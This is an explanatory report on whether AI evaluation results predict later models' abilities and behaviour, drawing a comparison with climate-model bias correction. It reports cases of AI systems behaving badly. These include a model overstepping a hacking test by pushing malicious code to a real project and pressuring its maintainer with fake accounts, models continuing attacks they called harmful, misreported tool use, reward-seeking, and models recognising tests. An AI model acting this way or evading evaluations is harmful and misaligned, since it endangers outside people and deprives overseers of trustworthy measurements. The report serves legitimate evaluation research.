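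Time horizons still have a ceiling, although they were supposed to avoid one, because any set of tasks has a longest task. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't, to place the model's ability between them. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures to fit, the curve could cross 50% at almost any task length beyond those of most tasks in the set, which is why the interval was so wide.

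METR introduced its larger task set at the end of January 2026. In its February progress report, it described the set as nearly saturated and said it was planning even longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

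Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on the horizons METR can measure, but they are expensive to build and to time. Cotra also points out that a team can usually divide a month of software work into smaller pieces, unlike an hour spent on one bug. If agents can divide projects in the same way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might also manage much longer ones, and its horizon would jump without a matching jump in ability. The old doubling time would then fail to predict later horizons, even if METR measured every task perfectly.

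Evaluators who switch to a harder test also have to link its results to those from the old test, and METR's change of tasks shows that linking them can alter the trend. Until evaluators have done both, some forecasts can't be checked. Cotra's original prediction of 24 hours is one example, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

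## Does the gap between test scores and real ability stay the same?

When researchers have measured the gap on successive models, it has usually changed. Scores fall short of a model's ability when evaluators give it too little computing power or poor tools, and they exceed its practical ability when the test tasks are easier or cleaner than real work. In hacking tests, the shortfall has grown with newer models. In programming, the excess is large, but there is only weak evidence on whether it is growing.

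Suppose a model fixes 50% of the bugs in a test, but its fixes are good enough to use for only 35% of all the bugs. With a larger budget, it would fix 65%. The 50% score then understates what the model can do on the test by 15 points and overstates its usable work by 15 points. These errors add up to zero, but the score is still wrong for both purposes. The underestimate matters more for assessing misuse, because an attacker may spend more on a model than its evaluators did, while the overestimate matters more for forecasting economic effects.

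### How developers allow for weak elicitation

One remedy is a safety margin. If a developer considers a model dangerous at a score of 60% and expects test scores to fall up to 15 points below the model's real ability, it adds safeguards at 45%. This is a bias correction that assumes a fixed error, so the margin is wide enough only while the gap stays within 15 points.

Developers can also try to reduce the shortfall by fine-tuning the model (training it further on tasks like those in the test), so that it doesn't fail because of an unfamiliar format or a habit of refusing. Or they can give it a larger computing budget, so that it can work longer or try again. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies of misuse vary both, along with the supporting software and the users' experience with the model. No published study appears to compare how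 much extra fine-tuning raises scores across model generations, so the evidence below concerns budgets, repeated attempts and prompts.

Failing to draw out a model's full ability in testing also affects forecasts. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. If two teams, each using its own supporting software, test two different models, the difference in scores reflects the quality of both the software and the models, and so does any trend fitted to those scores.

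### Larger budgets help newer models more

Evaluators usually set a budget for how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process during a task. Much of the evidence on these budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised the limit on its private hacking tasks to 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular raised the limit on its own private tasks to 1,000 steps. Newer models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while models from before November 2025 gained less from the increase. About 8% of AISI's tasks were beyond every model until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which an attacker could easily afford.

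The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. A margin fitted on an older model whose success rate had already levelled off would be close to zero for the same increase in budget.

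AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation. In hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A weak model would have failed those tasks anyway, so the limit barely lowers its score, but a stronger model is stopped on tasks it could have finished. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

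AISI's estimates of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, show how a margin can become too small:

| | One recent model | Current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Horizon with 50 million tokens | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| Gap as a difference | 3 hours 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Gap as a ratio | 6 | 7 |

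Suppose a developer fits its margin on the model in the first column and has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 8 hours. It tests a frontier model with 2.5 million tokens and measures 2 hours. Adding the old difference gives 5 hours 20 minutes, so the developer adds no safeguards, although the model would reach 14 hours with the larger budget. Multiplying by the old ratio gives 12 hours, which is still too low but leads to the right decision. As with rainfall, the result depends on whether the developer treats the error as a fixed amount or a proportion, and the proportion is much more stable in this example.

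The ratio may not stay stable for long. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that continued, the high-budget horizon would triple each time the low-budget one doubled, and the ratio between them would grow by half. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because AISI has said the longest task in its suite is 12 hours. The latest models also scored higher with more than 100 million tokens, so 50 million is not enough to show their full ability.

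A separate study by Lyptus Research found a similarly large effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. This result covers only one model, so it can't show whether the gain changes from one model to the next.

### Other methods help newer models less

The pattern is less uniform outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same software, prompts and budgets. Raising the budget well above its usual level added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but less than 1.5 points on two software tests and a medical one. The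 gains on the first two tests varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, so the average would be a poor correction for any particular model. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

The researchers also split each budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

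Part of the reason is that a second independent attempt of the same length raises the chance of success by p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt. That is 9 percentage points for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, 25 points at 50%, and 9 again at 90%. The gain grows and then shrinks as models improve, so no fixed margin for repeated attempts would suit every model.

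A prompt that raises one model's score may not help a later model. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's score on 100 problems from 88% to 97%, but GPT-5 scored 97% with or without it. Adding GPT-4o's 9-point gain to GPT-5's score with the plain prompt would give an impossible 106%. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 2.36 points lower with the elaborate prompt than with a simpler one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

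A developer that uses one margin for every kind of weak elicitation is therefore combining errors that change in different directions. The margin for a small budget may need to grow while the margin for a poor prompt shrinks.

Strong elicitation can also overstate real ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, which added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right but only 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker usually gets this feedback, by seeing whether an attack worked, but someone with an unanswered research question doesn't. Even without feedback, the researchers credited a model if any of its submissions was right, though a user might not know which one to believe.

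### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified is the best-studied case of test scores exceeding practical ability. It contains 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. Epoch AI describes the tasks as mainly simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of these projects. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

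Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also had them judge human fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24 percentage points higher than their approval rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

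METR's data also come closest to tracking one such gap across model generations. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates (standard error 5.5), which would mean that the gap is widening. But the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than test scores. The study is strong evidence that the gap exists but only weak evidence that it is growing. The newest model it covers is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there appears to be no comparable review of fixes by 2026 models.

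METR does not attribute the gap to a lack of ability. The models had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. Some of the apparent inflation in scores may therefore be another failure to elicit the models' full ability.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report didn't mention, and others checked for features that the report didn't describe.

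OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

The faulty problems distort the scores of stronger models more. Suppose a model fails all 82 faulty problems, which are about 16% of the test. They account for roughly a quarter of its failures if it scores 40%, and about four fifths if it scores 80%. Memorised answers raise the score instead, by an amount that depends on each model's training data. A correction that suited a model from 2024 is therefore unlikely to suit one from 2026. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for this test came within about 6 points of the later score, but that is weak evidence that it predicted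 real programming ability.

METR had earlier checked 27 problems and found only one in which the tests rejected a valid fix. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI examined the problems that were hardest for o3 and looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR judged a small sample of fixes that models had actually written.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test on which the best models' pass rate has risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that test's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. If 30% are broken and a model passes 80%, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, since OpenAI found that some tasks have tests that check too little.

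### Grading by the maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. One check runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

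In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the remaining lines would still go to the old place, so the solution failed. Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

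The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, require larger changes and have 43% more criteria that can block a merge. Cognition reported the same models' scores on this version and the previous one, including these five:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
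| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 score less than 5 points apart on the older version and almost 22 points apart on the newer one. An evaluator who measured Kimi K3's drop between versions and subtracted it from Opus 5.5's older score would predict that Opus 5.5 scores 28% on the newer version, but it actually scores 45.5%.

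The strongest models' scores fell least on the harder version of Cognition's test, which suggests that the gap between lenient and strict standards may shrink as models improve. METR's data hint at the opposite. Cognition's result is also limited because it compared models that were available at the same time, and both versions of its test grade by a maintainer's standard. The drop therefore reflects harder tasks and stricter criteria, and it doesn't measure how far a test score exceeds performance at work.

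### From test scores to help for people

The effect of AI tools on people's work is a more direct measure of practical ability. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. The best models could then resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and few people would have predicted a slowdown from those scores. But the trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it can't show how the relation between scores and productivity has changed since.

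For dangerous abilities, researchers use human uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

They collected nine evaluations. A study in which 15 teams planned attacks with biological weapons found a ratio of 0.94, and OpenAI found 1.15 among 100 people who did research tasks related to biological threats. Neither effect was statistically significant. Anthropic's trials give ratios for several Claude models:

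| Task | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to acquire bioweapons, first trial | 2.1 | | | |
| Plan to acquire bioweapons, second trial | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | |
| Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 | | 1.82 | 1.97 |

In the virus trial, the ratio rose with each newer model. But Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 2.1 in one trial of the planning task and 1.5 in the other, a difference four times as large as the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not publish the sample sizes for these trials, so it is hard to judge how much of the variation is noise. A better-written plan also may not make an attack more likely to succeed.

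There appears to be no study that measures how far benchmark scores overstate or understate uplift in one generation of models after another. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless propose predicting uplift from benchmarks, because a large human trial can take months and new models arrive faster than that. Researchers would fit a formula on older models:

U = β₁ × first benchmark score + β₂ × second benchmark score + …

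They would then enter a new model's scores into the formula and run a human trial if the predicted uplift passed a threshold, with occasional spot checks otherwise. The proposal assumes that each β stays constant, and there is very little data to test that. The virus trial covers three models, and fitting a straight line uses two of them, which leaves only one to check it. If a newer model helped people more than its benchmark scores implied, the formula would predict too little uplift and no trial would follow, so only a spot check could reveal the error.

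## Does behaviour under test keep predicting behaviour in use?

Tests built from real conversations have predicted how often a new chatbot will misbehave, typically to within a factor of about 1.5, though one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Conventional safety tests are a weaker guide. When asked, a model can nearly always tell them from ordinary use, and some recent models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without improving it elsewhere.

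### A power law for rare responses

A safety test may contain a thousand requests, while leading chatbots receive billions a day. A harmful answer that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test but will appear many times a day in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that lets developers estimate such risks from a small sample.

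A model's answers vary, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful one, even if the model has refused it every time so far. Researchers can estimate that probability by sampling many answers to the same request. Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability among n requests roughly follows a power law:

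−log(highest probability) = C × n^(−k)

They fit the constants C and k to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample. Suppose k is 0.3, so that ten times as many requests halve the left-hand side:

| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tests 1,000 requests can estimate the first two rows directly, because about one request in 100 reaches the tenth-highest probability in the sample. The other two rows must be extrapolated. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this form, though it also allows two others.

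To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these into small test samples and large simulated deployments, and used two Claude models and the base versions of both. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points, so these misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make the AI model look safer than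 it is.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself to another computer, and varied the instructions that set it up for a particular job. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than the alternative.

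Small probabilities can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The law extrapolates to more requests to the same model, not to a new model. Its constants, C and k, describe one model and one source of requests, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether constants fitted on one model also fit its successor. They also assumed that requests in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, although attackers adapt and users bring new kinds of work to a more capable model. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from thirty years of records, which is reasonable as long as the climate stays the same.

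### Predictions checked after release

The only way to learn how reliable such forecasts are is to record them and compare them with what happens. Chan proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written in 2024 for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A regulator would build new tests related to those a developer had already run, then ask the developer to predict, without running them, which ones the model would pass. If its yes-or-no predictions were right only about half the time, the regulator might demand more testing or block the release.

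Chan was unsure whether this would be worth the trouble, since the regulator could simply run the extra tests. The proposal also measures how well one set of tests predicts another. If a model recognises both sets as tests and behaves well on both, the developer could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

OpenAI compared models' behaviour in a test before release with their behaviour in use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted how often the new replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader counted the same categories in real conversations with the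 new model. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

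Williams and colleagues also tried to correct the results of those usual tests. Their method is the closest thing in AI evaluation to a climate bias correction. For each category, they fitted a line on three older models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

They then entered GPT-5.4's test result to predict its rate in use. The correction assumes that α and β stay the same from one model to the next, and it was fitted to only three models. For extremist content, none of those three older models failed any test prompt, so the fit had no real variation in test results to use.

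The simulation had a smaller error than this correction in six of nine categories. A cruder rival, the assumption that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model, was harder to beat. The table gives the number of GPT-5.4 categories in which the simulation was more accurate:

| Simulation compared with | Rate changed by less than 1.5 times | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more |
|---|---|---|
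| The corrected test result | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Assuming no change | 3 of 9 | 8 of 11 |

Across all 20 categories, there was no statistical evidence that the simulation did better than assuming no change. It did better where the rates changed, which is where a forecast is most useful, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so stationarity was a fairly good assumption for these two models, as it often is for a small amount of warming.

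The largest error was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after the release, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the large errors. If it had been perfect, using GPT-5.2's conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

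That is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the users in this study had only moved from one GPT-5 model to the next, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. The median variation in misbehaviour rates while a single model was in use was also larger than the median change from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The results therefore depend on which weeks are sampled.

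The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and found that these older conversations were still somewhat useful. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulation picked the better of two models 64% of the time.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, but revised them six weeks later, after improving the simulation. The revised forecasts came after the release, though the team had not yet looked at the real rates. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the failures that most worry safety researchers.

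### Can models tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test doesn't show how it behaves in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all on GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, which means acting as its developers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about how the model's work would be judged or overseen, which they call metagaming.

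| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend, and reward hacking means earning a good mark without doing the task properly.)

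The first measure shows what the model can work out when asked. The model relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions, and wrongly labelled some real homework conversations as tests. The second and third measures show what the model brings up unprompted, but only if it writes the thought down. The measures can disagree widely. In the reward-hacking tests, 1.2%, 76% or 100% of transcripts counted as "aware", depending on the definition.

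This makes it hard to say whether awareness rises with capability. The best recent evidence comes from AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They checked the models' reasoning for two different suspicions, that the surroundings were fake and that the exercise was a test of the model's alignment.

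The first suspicion became much more common in successive OpenAI models. The share of runs in which the model stated that its tool results were fabricated rose from less than 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. The second suspicion was much more common in Anthropic's latest models than in the earlier Claude Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in 2% of runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

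Awareness of being tested has risen in several recent series of models, but it does not follow automatically from capability. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but hardly ever raised the possibility that it was being tested. A rise in written remarks about testing could also mean that newer models are more inclined to mention what earlier models noticed but did not mention.

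A model that suspects its target is fake may attack more readily than it would attack a real one, so the test overstates the danger. A model that suspects someone is checking its alignment may hold back, so the test understates the danger. GPT-6 Astra attacked an outside target in 32% of runs and said that its tools' results were fabricated in 89%, so it did both in at least 21% of runs.

### Why newer models attacked less

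AISI's exercises grew out of an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom it described as part of the exercise. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations.

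The simulated exercises tested whether models would do something similar in other settings. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, which reason appeared most often in its reasoning:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
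| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. Improved training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have attacked less because they recognised the exercise as a test of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

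Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. Test awareness alone could then explain the whole fall from 60% to 1% only if the model recognised the test in about 98% of runs. If it recognised the test in 80% of runs, an overall rate of 1% would mean that it attacked in 5% of the others. That would be a large improvement on 60%, but five times the rate measured in the test. A mixture of test awareness and real improvement therefore seems more likely than either alone, though models may recognise a test without writing it down, so nobody knows how often they do.

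The reasons for not attacking matter too. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, and a more capable model can overcome more of them. OpenAI's next two models in the comparison attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Anthropic's rate rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5. The 8% may be too low, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its working text in 153 of its 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the increases at both companies. Anyone who took GPT-5.5's zero as a sign of good intentions and expected the same from GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong.

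### What a correction for awareness assumes

The arithmetic above can serve as a simple correction:

rate when unaware = rate on the test ÷ (1 − share of runs in which the model recognises the test)

The formula assumes that a model never misbehaves when it recognises the test, that runs with and without recognition are otherwise alike, and that evaluators can measure recognition. The last assumption causes the most trouble, because when recognition is common, small errors in measuring it produce large errors in the result. For a model that misbehaves in 1% of test runs, the formula gives a rate of 2% if the model recognised half of the runs as tests, 10% if it recognised 90% and 50% if it recognised 98%. The same problem arises when evaluators correct for a grader whose Youden's J is close to zero. If evaluators applied the formula to GPT-5.2's reward-hacking tests, one measure of recognition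 would leave the rate almost unchanged, another would multiply it by about four, and the third would require dividing by zero.

The formula doesn't help with a model that never misbehaved, because it still gives a rate of zero. Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs. If every run was informative, the true rate could be up to about 1%. If the model recognised 80% of the runs as tests, only 60 were informative, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

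Another approach is to make the test so realistic that the model can't recognise it. Williams and colleagues do this by reusing real conversations, and GPT-5.2 labelled their simulated replies as tests about as often as it did real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because agents open files and call other services, whose responses the evaluators must imitate. Williams and colleagues used another language model to do this. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original code, past tool results and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Souly and colleagues also found that models were close to chance at telling AISI's test transcripts from real use.

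This approach assumes that the model under test is no better at spotting a simulation than the model used to check that simulation. In OpenAI's experiment with agents, the judge was based on GPT-5.4 and the model under test was GPT-5.5. A more capable model might notice flaws that both miss, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model. Clues can also come from the computer system the test runs on. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which an agent inside one of the institute's isolated test systems worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

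Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, more cautiously, that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model said that its surroundings were simulated. Models are sometimes wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in July, and OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the surroundings were real. This rule prevents evaluators from dismissing bad results, but it doesn't provide a corrected rate or a way to work out how much to discount good results. For that reason, AISI advised caution about its own results in April 2026, after finding that Opus 4.7 never continued an act of sabotage in its tests, while Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time.

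### When training changes the relation

A climate model's bias does not depend on whether anyone measures it, but developers train AI models by reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble their tests. The model tries many answers, and a grader rewards the good ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one such run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader rewarded.

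If a model treats a safety test as something a grader will mark, more training of this kind could improve its behaviour on the test relative to its behaviour in use. The same process that makes the model more capable would then also change the bias. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not compare tests with deployment. But *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the habit to spread. Its mathematical framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward, over tricks that work in only one kind of task.

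Safety training can have a similar effect on the test itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. Suppose that α is 1 in a correction like the one Williams and colleagues fitted, so the predicted failure rate in use falls in proportion to the failure rate on the test. If such training cuts the failure rate on the test to a tenth but leaves conduct in use unchanged, the correction will wrongly predict a tenfold improvement in use. Researchers could not detect this mistake from data on the earlier models used to fit the correction, because those models had not been trained on such cases.

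Other kinds of training did carry over. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. So a better test score may reflect a real improvement, and evaluators have more reason to think it does if the training did not resemble the test. The evidence on how often training carries over is mixed. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

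AISI's replay of the July incident shows poor generalisation within a single task. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, and gave it a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these statements, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25.

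Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. A safety test that relied on Mythos 5's answers would have shown that it understood the harm, but not that it went ahead anyway.

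## Where does the comparison with climate break down?

The most serious difference from climate is that testing an AI model can change how it behaves. Models may detect a test, and developers may train them on similar tasks, so corrections can fail in ways that have no equivalent in the climate. On the other hand, new AI models arrive within months and evaluators can measure many of their errors directly, whereas nobody can observe the climate of 2085 for decades. Replacing a weather forecasting model is therefore a closer precedent for a new AI model than a warming climate is.

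### What has to carry over

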